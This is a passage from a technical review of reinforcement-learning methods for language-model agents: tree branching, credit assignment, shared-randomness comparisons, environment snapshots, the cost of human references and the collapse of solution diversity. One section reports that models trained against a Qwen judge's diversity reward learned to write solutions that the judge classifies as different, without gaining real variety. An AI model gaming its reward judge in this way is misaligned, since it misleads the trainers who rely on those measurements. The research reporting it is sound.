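### Where should a tree branch?

Tree-GRPO forks at randomly chosen steps, but never in the middle of one. When Ji and colleagues let the tree fork at any word fragment instead, accuracy on the multi-document questions fell from 36.8% to 22.2%, well below the accuracy with separate runs. They suggest that a fork in the middle of a step has no clear purpose and splits the credit for what should count as one decision.

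A popular alternative is to fork where the model is uncertain. Hou and colleagues fork at the word fragments the model gave the lowest probability, often words such as "since", "but" and "wait". At the smaller of two budgets, this produced at least one correct response for 56.9% of problems, compared with 54.8% for random forks and 52.4% for independent responses. At the larger budget, the figures were 71.0%, 70.0% and 67.4% respectively. Using a tree therefore mattered more than choosing where to fork, although these figures measure how often the search finds a correct answer rather than how good the feedback is.

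For agents, *AT²PO* (2026) expands the most uncertain steps and adds a penalty for returning to the same place. But uncertainty may be a poor guide to which decisions matter. In trees that Fu and colleagues recorded, the score used to select steps had a correlation of −0.05 to 0.11 with how much the results of sibling branches differed. An agent can be unsure how to phrase a command even when every phrasing leads to the same result.

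Other methods branch where something changes during the run. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) makes four runs and forks each one at the boundary where its measure of the model's belief shifts most. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, go back to steps after which the model gave the correct answer a lower probability. This comes closer to finding a mistake, but it requires a known answer.

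One can also always fork at the boundary between thinking and acting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, have a model write $K$ separate thoughts and then produce $m$ answers from each. A thought's value is the average result of its answers. As $K$ grows, the variance of a thought's standardised score approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m\,\tau^2}$$

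where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in results from that thought due to luck, and $\tau^2$ is the variance in true value among thoughts. (This is a first-order approximation.) More thoughts make the baseline more accurate, but a thought with one answer still gets its score from one result. Only more answers per thought bring the noise towards zero. For a plan to patch the pipeline, the standard deviation of the average result is 0.46 with one continuation and 0.23 with four.

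In tests, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% on school mathematics problems when trained with four thoughts and four answers per thought, compared with 65.1% when trained with 16 thoughts and one answer per thought. Each training step also took 133 seconds instead of 225. The time saving depends on thoughts being long and answers short. Branching after the plan would save little time for an agent that writes a brief plan and then works for an hour, because nearly all the computation comes after the plan.

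### When the search selects a step for its own score

Methods that choose where to fork create a problem that random forks avoid. *AT²PO* selects steps with high *surprisal*, meaning that the agent gave a low probability to what it wrote. The search then returns to the point before the selected step and has the agent generate a new sibling. Fu and colleagues argue that the two steps are not equivalent samples, even though they have the same parent and come from the same policy, because the selected step passed a filter based on its own score and its sibling did not. If that score is related to the final result, the two steps have different expected results.

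Suppose the pipeline agent reaches a step where it writes a sensible command 90% of the time and a garbled one 10% of the time. It succeeds in 40% of runs after a sensible command, but in only 10% after a garbled one. Garbled text has high surprisal, so the search selects it. A newly sampled sibling is usually sensible and has an expected success rate of 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37. Averaging the two children gives their parent a value of 0.235 instead of the correct 0.37, which makes the earlier decisions on that path look worse than they were.

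The garbled command is worse than its sibling and should get less credit, so part of the gap between the two children is justified. The mistake is treating that command as typical of what the agent does at that point.

To test for this effect, Fu and colleagues generate two fresh siblings from the same parent. Neither has passed the filter, so their expected difference is zero as long as the search treats them alike afterwards. Early in training, selected steps scored 0.076 below fresh siblings on average (95% interval 0.056 to 0.096), while the difference between two fresh siblings was 0.001, with an interval that included zero. The two figures come from different sets of trees because the original method generates only one fresh sibling at a time. But another analysis of 1,536 pairs also found that selected steps led to a correct answer 7.8 percentage points less often than their siblings.

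Their method, SIPO, makes three changes:

- **Scaling:** It standardises the surprisal scores before subtracting the penalty for existing siblings, so the penalty keeps the same relative strength as the agent changes.
- **Fresh pairs:** It generates two fresh siblings at each of three steps per round instead of one at each of six, so the total number of runs stays at 22.
- **Rank correction:** It adjusts the results of selected steps according to how highly they ranked.

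For a step that ranked $r$ out of $n$ candidates, the corrected value is

$$\tilde{V} = V - a\,h(r,n)$$

Here $a$ is the change in result associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the selection score, estimated from all the candidates in the previous batch. The function $h(r,n)$ approximates the expected $r$-th largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If $a$ is −0.06 and there are 20 candidates, $h$ is 1.87 for the top-ranked step, so its value rises by 0.11, while the sixth-ranked step's value rises by 0.04.

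This correction uses rank and ignores the step's content, so it will also raise the score of a step that deserved a low one. It was also somewhat too strong, predicting an average gap of 0.105 when the observed gap was 0.078, though the difference could be due to chance.

SIPO improved on AT²PO's reported results by 0.75 to 1.45 points on multi-document questions across three models, and by 0.51 to 1.18 points on single-document ones. In tests of the separate parts on one of these models, SIPO raised accuracy by 3.60 points, from 42.98% to 46.58%, but the gain over AT²PO's reported 45.83% was only 0.75 points. Scaling alone added 1.45 points. The rank correction added 0.38 points alone and 1.80 when combined with the other two changes. Fu and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best checkpoint on the evaluation questions, so small differences may not be reliable. They also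 say they haven't established that correcting the selection effect caused the gains.

Mukherjee and colleagues use weights to correct for how likely the search is to select each step. Suppose the search selects between two candidate steps with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the selected step's result by twice its probability gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5, so each candidate counts for exactly half on average. The full method uses approximate scores and also keeps the original step in the tree, so this exact guarantee doesn't apply to it.

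### Many branches but few independent starts

With a fixed budget, using more branches from each start means using fewer starts. This tradeoff is a particular problem for judging strategy, because an agent often commits to a strategy early. In Tree-GRPO, each branch continues from the end of an existing step, so all the runs in a tree share their first step. The scores inside the tree roughly cancel for that step, so only the comparison between trees can grade it. If the pipeline agent settles on patching or tracing in its first step, two starts will both be patching attempts 81% of the time. In those cases, the comparison between trees is between two patching attempts, no matter how many branches each tree has.

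Runs with a shared beginning also tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information about the agent's average than the same number of independent runs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same tree, $R$ runs in trees of equal size $k$ are worth

$$\frac{R}{1 + \rho\,(k-1)}$$

independent runs. Fu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.385 between runs with the same first step. The table applies that figure, purely as an illustration, to the tree shapes that Ji and colleagues tested on multi-document questions with one round of branching:

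| Starts | Branches per tree | Total runs | Cost in full runs | Accuracy | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 33.9% | 16.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 24 | 16 | 36.1% | 13.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 24 | 15 | 36.5% | 11.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 24 | 14 | 37.3% | 8.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 24 | 13 | 35.3% | 4.6 |

Accuracy rose as branches replaced starts, then fell when only two starts remained. The smaller budget doesn't fully explain the fall, since two starts with more rounds of branching used 14 full runs and reached only 35.8% or 36.1%. With six runs each, two starts with two branches apiece reached 36.8%, compared with 33.6% for one start with five branches.

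The exact peak is less certain because one of the four question sets has only 125 questions but counts for a quarter of the average. Without that set, six starts do slightly better than four, and two starts are still the worst of the trees with 24 runs. Ji and colleagues conclude that the number of starts controls how widely the agent explores, while the number of branches controls how finely the feedback distinguishes between steps.

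This fits the idea that trees compare later choices well and opening plans poorly, but it isn't a direct test. The questions took only three or four steps, and an opening plan matters more in a task with a hundred. The experiments also measured the trained model's accuracy, not whether the tree had graded its openings correctly.

Branching right after the plan would give each opening several results, as Wang and colleagues do with thoughts. But a tree saves money by reusing long beginnings, and a branch that starts right after a short plan costs almost as much as a full run. Four plans with four continuations each would cost nearly as much as 16 full runs. *TRACE* (2026) therefore treats starting fresh and returning to the middle of an old run as competing uses of the same budget.

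## What does a reliable comparison cost?

A budget for comparisons can pay for fresh attempts, branches or an expert's time. The number of comparisons it covers depends first on how many runs it takes to tell two strategies apart.

### How many runs does it take?

Suppose one strategy succeeds with probability $p$ and a worse one with probability $q$. If each runs once, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the first result minus the second is $p-q$ on average. The two results are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$. Averaging the difference over $n$ such pairs divides its variance by $n$.

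The comparison picks the wrong strategy if the average difference falls below zero. A normally distributed quantity has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. For 95% confidence, $p-q$ therefore has to equal 1.645 standard deviations of the average, which gives

$$n \approx 2.7\,\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

For tracing and patching, with success rates of 0.80 and 0.30, this is 2.7 × 0.37/0.25, or about 4 pairs. The approximation is rough with so few runs. By exact calculation, tracing gets more passes than patching 89% of the time with four pairs, and ties 9% of the time. It takes seven pairs to raise the 89% to at least 95%.

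For success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the formula gives 134 pairs, or 268 runs. The gap is a fifth as large, which alone multiplies the number of pairs by 25 because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

The cost depends on the task. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long tasks across several desktop applications, puts the cost of 184 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 at about $260, or $1.41 each. At that price, seven pairs of runs cost about $20 and 134 pairs about $380. Having a model judge the runs adds about $0.65 per run. Other tasks require far more computation. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one research project that took an agent ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours. Comparing two approaches to that project with 134 pairs of runs would take over 600,000 GPU-hours.

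If the aim is just to choose a strategy, small gaps may not be worth resolving. Wrongly picking the 0.45 strategy lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, while wrongly picking patching lowers it by 50. Small gaps matter more in training, which adds up the scores of many decisions whose individual effects are small.

### Giving both runs the same luck

Much of the noise comes from the steps after the decision. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one run may fail because of an unlucky choice ten steps later. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes TWICE, a method that reduces this noise by using the same random numbers for the later steps of both runs.

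To see why this works, let $X$ and $Y$ be the results of the two runs. The variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance is zero if the runs are independent. If they share their luck, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. Now define

$$\rho = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)}$$

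which is the ordinary correlation when the two variances are equal. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = (1-\rho)\,\big[\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)\big]$$

The number of pairs needed is proportional to this variance, so it is also multiplied by $1-\rho$. The average correlation in Surio and colleagues' tests was 0.57, which would reduce 134 pairs to about 58.

With independent luck, the 0.55 strategy beats the 0.45 strategy in 30% of pairs, loses in 20% and ties in the rest. In the extreme case of perfectly shared luck, the 0.55 strategy would pass whenever the other did, so it would win 10% of pairs and never lose. A single pair with different results would then show which strategy is better, and 29 pairs would give a 95% chance of seeing one.

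To share luck between runs, TWICE uses a standard way of sampling from a language model, which adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. TWICE ties these random numbers to the turn, the line and the position within the line. At the decision being tested, it draws an alternative with fresh random numbers, then reuses the original run's numbers for every later turn. With an ordinary random seed, the two runs' random numbers would stop matching as soon as one message was longer than the other, and the average correlation was only 0.29. If the runs diverge, the estimate becomes noisier but remains unbiased, because each run is still a normal sample from the policy.

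Surio and colleagues checked the resulting scores on 1,036 decisions made by an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. They estimated the true advantage of each decision from 128 rollouts. Among decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction, the score had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time with Counterfactual Rollout Replay, whose branches have independent luck, and 6.9% with TWICE.

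This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a tie has no sign and TWICE produces more ties. Among the pairs used for training, 71% tied with TWICE and 48% tied with independent luck, while 22% and 30% pointed the right way. A single pair is therefore no better at finding the better action. In a small simulated problem with known values and ties broken at random, one pair was right 56% of the time with shared luck and 57% without. Using 16 pairs was right 89% of the time with shared luck and 76% without. Ties also do less harm in training than wrong signs, because a tie leaves the policy unchanged and a wrong sign pushes it in the wrong direction.

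The savings in computation are clearer. VinePPO, which estimates values from several independent completions, generated 3.20 times as many tokens as GRPO. TWICE generated 1.70 times as many, so it added 68% fewer tokens to GRPO's total than VinePPO did. With a 3-billion-parameter model, TWICE averaged 42.7% on seven question sets, compared with 40.8% for VinePPO and 37.4% for GRPO. A version of TWICE with independent randomness averaged 41.2%, so sharing randomness accounts for 1.5 points of the 5.3-point gain over GRPO.

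Some of the rest comes from choosing which decisions to test. TWICE branches with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{predicted chance that the results differ}}{\text{cost of the branch}}}$$

TWICE tested 14% to 19% of decisions on questions that the agent always or never answered correctly, and 52% to 58% on questions with mixed results. Testing all decisions at the same rate lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. TWICE also saves a run when the alternative matches the original action word for word, because the result must then be the same. This happened with 5% of alternatives early in training and 29% later.

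TWICE needs the same query to always get the same reply, so its tools must be deterministic or their answers cacheable. Randomly replacing 30% of the retrieved passages lowered the correlation to 0.36, although TWICE still did better than branches with independent randomness.

Shared luck also helps least when the two actions lead to very different results. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions with an advantage below 0.05 and 0.21 for those above 0.4. Switching from patching to tracing would change nearly everything the agent reads and writes afterwards, so the runs would share little luck. Fortunately, comparisons like this also need the fewest runs. Surio and colleagues tested agents with at most eight searches, and they note that tasks with dozens of tool calls remain untested.

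### When the environment cannot be run again

Some situations happen only once, so they can't be rerun with a different action. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second run with a prediction from a *world model*, a model trained to predict what an environment will do next. Its *counterfactual* world model is given the events that actually occurred and predicts what a different action would have changed, whereas an ordinary world model has to predict a new future, including all of its random events.

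The simplest way to train a model to predict what would have happened under a different action is to use pairs of runs that share the same randomness, but this requires a simulator. Without one, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction of the next state. They run it backwards to find the noise that would have produced the observed state, then forwards from that noise with a different action.

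The predicted results join the real one in a leave-one-out comparison. Errors in the model can bias the scores, and Kim and colleagues prove that this bias is at most proportional to the model's average error. They also show when the comparison becomes less noisy than one with independent runs. Let $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ measure how much luck moves the average result across all actions, and $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$ how much it changes the differences between actions. For exact predictions and a group of $m$ runs, it is enough that

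$$\sigma_{\text{luck}} \ge \big(1+\sqrt{m+4}\big)\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$$

For a group of four, luck has to affect the average result at least 3.8 times as much as it affects the differences.

The method was tested on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. Averaged over 15 training runs, agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary world model and 3.3% for real reruns with the same obstacles. The ordinary model's results had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a few very bad runs may explain much of its higher average.

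The game suits this method well because the obstacles don't depend on what the player does. A customer's reply depends heavily on what the agent wrote, so it would be much harder to keep the luck fixed while changing the action. None of the tests involved language-model agents. For now, the method is a promising idea for environments that can't be rerun, but it doesn't replace rerunning where that is possible.

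### Copying a live environment

Most software tasks can be rerun, but each branch needs its own copy of the original files, memory and running programs. If the restart restores only the files, a running program may still hold file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk.

One way to restore everything is to start over and replay the agent's earlier actions. This needs no model calls, but it took 14.2 seconds on average in software-repair tasks (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026, *DeltaBox*). About half of that time was spent repeating the actions, and nearly all the rest was spent restarting the agent and reloading its indexes.

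DeltaBox instead saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the runs that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of its files. They compared it with replay and with two systems that save a whole virtual machine:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
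| E2B (virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s, while the agent waits for the model | 0.002 s |

(DeltaBox keeps paused copies of the program in memory. If it has removed a copy to free up space, restoring takes about 0.009 seconds.)

Each save or restore takes a second or less, but a tree search saved its state 26 times and restored an earlier one 28 times on average. Saving and restoring took up 42% of the total time with E2B and 46% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

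The savings are larger for programs that take a long time to load. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied live sessions of a commercial chip-design program. Saving a session to disk and loading it into a new copy of the program took 86.5 seconds for one design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one. Their system took 1.03 and 3.01 seconds.

It does this by letting all branches share the same memory and copying a piece only when a branch changes it. Six separate copies of the larger design used 62.4 GB after some editing, while six branches used 40.9 GB. The system also needs no administrator rights, unlike most of the fast alternatives that Guo and colleagues list, so it can run on shared computers.

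Fast copying doesn't shorten the rest of the run. In the chip-design workflow, laying out the wiring takes minutes per branch and still accounts for most of the total time. Fast copying helps most when each branch is short and the program is slow to start. In another workflow that repairs errors in chip layouts, it cut the time for ten rounds on the largest design from 23.7 hours to 2.5.

### What no snapshot restores

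A snapshot covers only the agent's environment. Dong and colleagues point out, for example, that DeltaBox can't undo a write to a remote database. Undoing one requires help from the remote service, such as a transaction it can cancel or a second action that reverses the first. Another option is to hold back outgoing changes until the agent has settled on a branch.

These measures don't help once a person has reacted. Suppose the pipeline agent emails a supplier to ask why some dates are missing, and the developer then restores the earlier state to try a different approach. The agent no longer has a record of the email, but the supplier remembers it and may answer a second question differently, or not at all. The supplier's memory is an example of the hidden state that can bias a branch.

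A developer can avoid the problem by using a test copy of the service and a model that simulates the supplier. The comparison then shows which strategy works better with the simulated supplier, but that result may not hold with the real one.

### What does human time cost?

An expert's solution costs much more than an agent's run, although estimates vary with the task. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which agents gather information and present it in documents, each reference solution took about three hours to produce. At $15 an hour, a rate few specialists would accept, that is $45 per task, or $4,950 for 110 tasks.

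Finding a good strategy can take far longer than carrying it out. In *CaP-X* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to control robots, human experts took less than a day to write programs for simple tasks such as stacking a cube. Harder tasks, such as handing an object from one robot arm to the other, took two to three weeks each, including the time to find the right overall strategy. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a solution to one of these harder tasks would cost $8,000 to $12,000.

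When the reference is a physical demonstration, someone has to control the robot. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates the labour at about $290 per usable hour of data in North America and cites a quote of about $117 per hour in China.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models do tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, at the task length where they succeed half the time. At that ratio, one expert solution costs as much as about 33 agent runs, or 16 pairs. By the formula above, 16 pairs can distinguish success rates of 0.64 and 0.36, but not much closer ones. The ratio may fall further, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. But extra runs can't replace an expert solution if the agent never tries the expert's strategy.

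Careful human labeling also takes a lot of time. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people independently judged each of 1,128 runs by agents that operate computers and phones. The three disagreed on 282 runs, which went to two senior reviewers. The reviewers discarded 109 runs of poor quality, leaving 1,019. Including a second check of the hardest cases, the work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run kept.

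Most of that effort went into deciding whether the agent had completed the task, which is easier than deciding whether it had chosen the best strategy. The second check still found 18 wrong labels among 373 difficult runs. Model judges are much cheaper, but on the 284 hardest runs, the best of the 27 that Sun and colleagues tested was right less than 70% of the time.

Finally, someone has to build the task and its verifier. *AgentSynth* (2025) calculates that this took about 4.4 hours of human work per task for OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and 17.1 hours for TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. AI companies buy such environments on a large scale. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. But developers can reuse a finished environment for every later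 comparison on the same task, while the scores from a group of attempts go out of date as the agent changes.

### What each source of alternatives costs

The table uses $1.41 per agent run and leaves out the cost of building the task. Actual prices depend on the model and the length of the task.

| Source of the alternative | Cost per task | What can be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts by the agent | About $11 | Successful runs, as examples or references |
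| Reference merged from five successful runs | About $20 if 35% of runs succeed | The whole reference |
| Branch from the middle of a run | About $0.70 per branch | The start of the run and the snapshot |
| Branch with shared luck | The same per branch, but often fewer branches | Also the original run's random numbers |
| Counterfactual world model | No further real runs once trained | The model, while the environment behaves as before |
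| Computed shortest solution | Under a second of computing in a small, closed environment | The solution and its proof that nothing shorter exists |
| Expert's solution | $45 for three hours at $15 an hour; weeks of work for hard robot tasks | The solution, for every later agent, until the task changes |

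## How likely is a better strategy to be among the alternatives?

Eight attempts at the pipeline cost about $11, but they can only show that patching is a poor strategy if at least one of them does something else. If the agent uses the better strategy in a share $p$ of its attempts, the chance that $n$ independent attempts include it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The pipeline agent traces the root cause in 10% of its attempts, so the probability that at least one of eight attempts does so is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. If it traced the root cause in 1% of its attempts, the probability would be 8%.

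| Share of attempts that trace | Chance of a trace in 8 attempts | Chance in 64 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost at $1.41 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 29 | $41 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 299 | $422 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 2,995 | $4,223 |

Tracing also succeeds only 80% of the time, so the chance of at least one successful trace among eight attempts is 49% in the first row. And the developer doesn't know in advance how often the agent traces. If it doesn't trace in any of eight attempts, it may never trace, or it may trace up to 31% of the time, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance that none of the eight attempts uses tracing.

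When all eight attempts in a group use patching and none use tracing, GRPO still gives a positive score to some patch if at least one attempt passes and at least one fails, which happens in 94% of such groups. If two pass, each gets +1.73. From these scores, the agent mostly learns to patch more skilfully.

### Attempts that look different may share a strategy

Eight patches can edit different files and still use the same strategy, so counting attempts can overstate the number of alternatives. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this in mathematics and define *approach-level diversity* as the variety of strategies among correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry.

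The researchers tested whether people can apply this definition by having annotators compare 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two annotators per pair. The annotators agreed on 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16. A judge model, GPT-5.2, matched the resulting labels on 85% of the pairs. It was wrong on 2 of the 64 pairs the annotators agreed on, so it must have disagreed with the researchers on about 10 of the 16 disputed ones. This suggests the judge is good at clear cases, but the borderline cases may not have a reliable answer.

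Common automatic measures, which compare words or embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), are more error-prone. Light rewording alone made them rate solutions with the same approach as less similar than solutions with different approaches.

### Training tends to narrow the choice

Lee and colleagues then used the judge to count the distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem, before and after GRPO training. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the average count fell from 2.302 to 1.786, while the first-try success rate on a separate set of olympiad problems rose from 15.2% to 27.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average count fell from 1.956 to 1.761 and the success rate rose from 19.1% to 37.1%. The count always covers 16 correct solutions, so the higher accuracy can't explain the fall.

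The trained models weren't obviously worse, and they solved more problems at least once in 32 tries. But feedback that scores attempts against one another has only those attempts as its standard, and the standard weakens as the attempts become more alike. This is harmless if the attempts converge on the best strategy, but training doesn't guarantee that.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, explain how narrowing can happen even among equally good solutions. A verifier gives every correct solution the same reward. A solution with a small early lead appears more often, gets more reinforcement, and then appears more often still. Rare solutions lose influence because training seldom sees them.

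The same thing slows the recovery of a better strategy. Suppose the pipeline agent has one adjustable preference score for patching and one for tracing, and turns them into probabilities in the standard way. The average push on the score for tracing is then

$$p(1-p)\times 0.50$$

where 0.50 is the gap in success rates. The push is 0.045 when the agent traces 10% of the time and about 0.005 when it traces 1% of the time. Tracing is just as good in both cases, but the agent learns this nine times more slowly in the second.

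d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose verifier identifies which solution an answer uses as well as whether it's correct. Across five kinds of problem and three training methods, the variety of correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the Python tasks, the model initially solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way, and after one kind of training it did so for as few as 22.

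More attempts may not help much in finding a better strategy. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly coloured all 128 graphs on each of eight tries, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 tries found between one and four. These counts don't directly measure the number of strategies, because the same strategy may have produced two different colourings, and the second may be no more useful than the first.

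A model's solutions can also be compared with an outside list of known methods. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 20 difficult competition problems and merged those with the same core idea. They measured what share of these human methods appeared among a model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The original model found two of five methods on one geometry problem and one of four on one counting problem. These aren't typical, since they are two of the problems where it did worst relative to a trained model, but they show how much 32 attempts can miss. The human list is also limited to methods that people have written down.

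### Do agents narrow in the same way on long tasks?

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles with short answers. The evidence on longer tasks is thinner and less consistent.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the clearest example of narrowing. A model proposed ideas for training a small language model to a lower loss, and an automated system implemented and ran them. At the start, 51 of 128 proposals were variants of two simple ideas, and after reinforcement learning on the results, 119 of 128 were. The average reward rose, but the best result in each batch showed no clear upward trend. One excellent idea is more useful in research than many safe ones, so the higher average did not make up for the lost variety.

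Other papers also describe agents repeating themselves. In an example from *SWE-Replay* (2026), a coding agent kept returning to the same wrong file across repeated attempts, while branches from earlier attempts reached the right one. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that research agents whose training had collapsed could still produce long runs while making nearly identical searches. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent trained with GiGPO took the same route in seven of eight successful runs of a simulated household task.

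Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning can expand what an agent can do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave agents 64 tries at each of 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the first. The original model solved 77 questions at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained on the same data to imitate expert runs solved 73. The gain over the original model could easily be chance, since the reinforcement learning version solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved. The gap between the two trained versions is more convincing, since the reinforcement learning version solved nine questions that the imitation version didn't and missed only one that the imitation version solved.

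This is consistent with the findings on narrowing, because an agent can solve more tasks while having fewer ways to solve each one. Variety may also matter less than one might expect. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 tasks and found no significant association between the diversity of their solutions and their final performance. But a moderate association would be easy to miss with only six agents. Broader search also tended to work better when opportunities for improvement were sparse.

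### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu and colleagues try to counter the narrowing by changing the scores. A judge model sorts the attempts in a group by strategy. If $f$ attempts share a strategy, each one's GRPO score $z$ becomes

$$\frac{z}{f^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose seven of eight pipeline attempts patch and one traces, and the trace and two of the patches pass. With $\alpha = 1$, the trace keeps its score of +1.29, while each passing patch gets only +0.18.

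The division applies to failures as well. If the trace fails and three patches pass, the trace gets −0.77 and a failed patch gets −0.11. So a rare strategy that the agent can't yet carry out well gets a larger penalty than a familiar one. If all eight attempts patch, the formula shrinks every score by the same factor, so the scores don't favour tracing.

The trained model found more of the human methods than the model before any reinforcement learning on four of the 20 competition problems, and the same number on the other 16. It found all five methods on the geometry problem, up from two, and three of the four on the counting problem, up from one. Because the earlier model had no reinforcement learning at all, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding rarity.

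Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea and got a worse result. They gave each correct solution an extra reward, which was larger when fewer solutions shared its approach. A Qwen model judged which solutions shared an approach. After training, they counted the approaches with the same Qwen model and again with GPT-5.2, which had not been used in training.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | First-try success | Approaches, Qwen judge | Approaches, independent judge |
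|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Extra reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 29.7% | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Smoothed version of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 29.4% | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Extra reward of $1/n$ | 29.5% | 1.708 | 1.492 |

(Here $n$ is the number of correct solutions with the same approach.)

According to the independent judge, all three rewards left the model with fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge would classify as different, rather than to solve problems in more ways. Lee and colleagues tested only one model size, and Hu and colleagues used a different judge and formula, so the two results can both be true. But anyone who trains a model on a judge's assessment of diversity should measure the outcome with another judge or with people.

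Fu and colleagues calculate diversity without a judge, using the record of the run, such as the locations the agent visited. They give each run a bonus for its average distance from the others, because a single bonus for the whole group would cancel out when the method subtracts the group average. In the household example, this bonus spread the eight runs over three successful routes.

The variety raised success on tasks with a known alternative from 77.1% to 85.4% when the user ruled out certain locations, and from 77.9% to 85.4% when locations became unavailable. Success without such obstacles fell slightly, from 99.2% to 97.5%. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose what to vary. For example, a bonus for opening different files would encourage the pipeline agent to patch in new places.

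### Keeping old solutions

Another option is to save good solutions before training makes them rare. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) does this for a model that writes database queries. Before reinforcement learning, the method prompts the original model to try approaches it hasn't used yet, and keeps one verified solution of each kind. During training, a small part of the objective rewards the model for reproducing these solutions.

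On the dataset used for training, the resulting model produced an average of 9.1 structurally distinct correct queries in 128 tries, compared with 6.2 for the best comparison model and 3.0 for GRPO. It kept 62% of the original model's strategies on that dataset and 60% on a second one, while the comparison models kept 30% to 39%. Its first-try success rate of 52.5% was at the lower end of the range for trained models, so the variety may slightly reduce first-try success.

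The replay has to continue throughout training. When Moussa and colleagues taught the model the saved solutions first and then ran ordinary GRPO, the number of distinct queries fell back to 3.0. The deliberate search for new approaches also mattered, since replaying random correct samples instead gave 7.4 distinct queries.

d'Aliberti and colleagues save solutions as they appear during training. They keep one example of each and rehearse them equally, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. This improved both accuracy and variety on average across three model sizes. As they acknowledge, replay retains only what sampling finds. A pipeline agent that has never completed a trace has no trace to save, and tasks with too few passing runs for a merged reference have little to replay either. Equal rehearsal also has no preference for the better strategy, so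 the agent would practise a lucky patch as often as a good trace.

Moussa and colleagues' strategies are query structures, such as joining two tables or using one query inside another. It is still unknown whether replay would preserve strategies that span a hundred steps.

### Borrowing attempts from other models

Different models tend to settle on different solutions, and d'Aliberti and colleagues found that mixing two models' answers covered more solutions than either model alone. So the comparison could include a trace from another model even if the pipeline agent never traces. An expert's run could also supply one, except where the agent already outperforms the experts.

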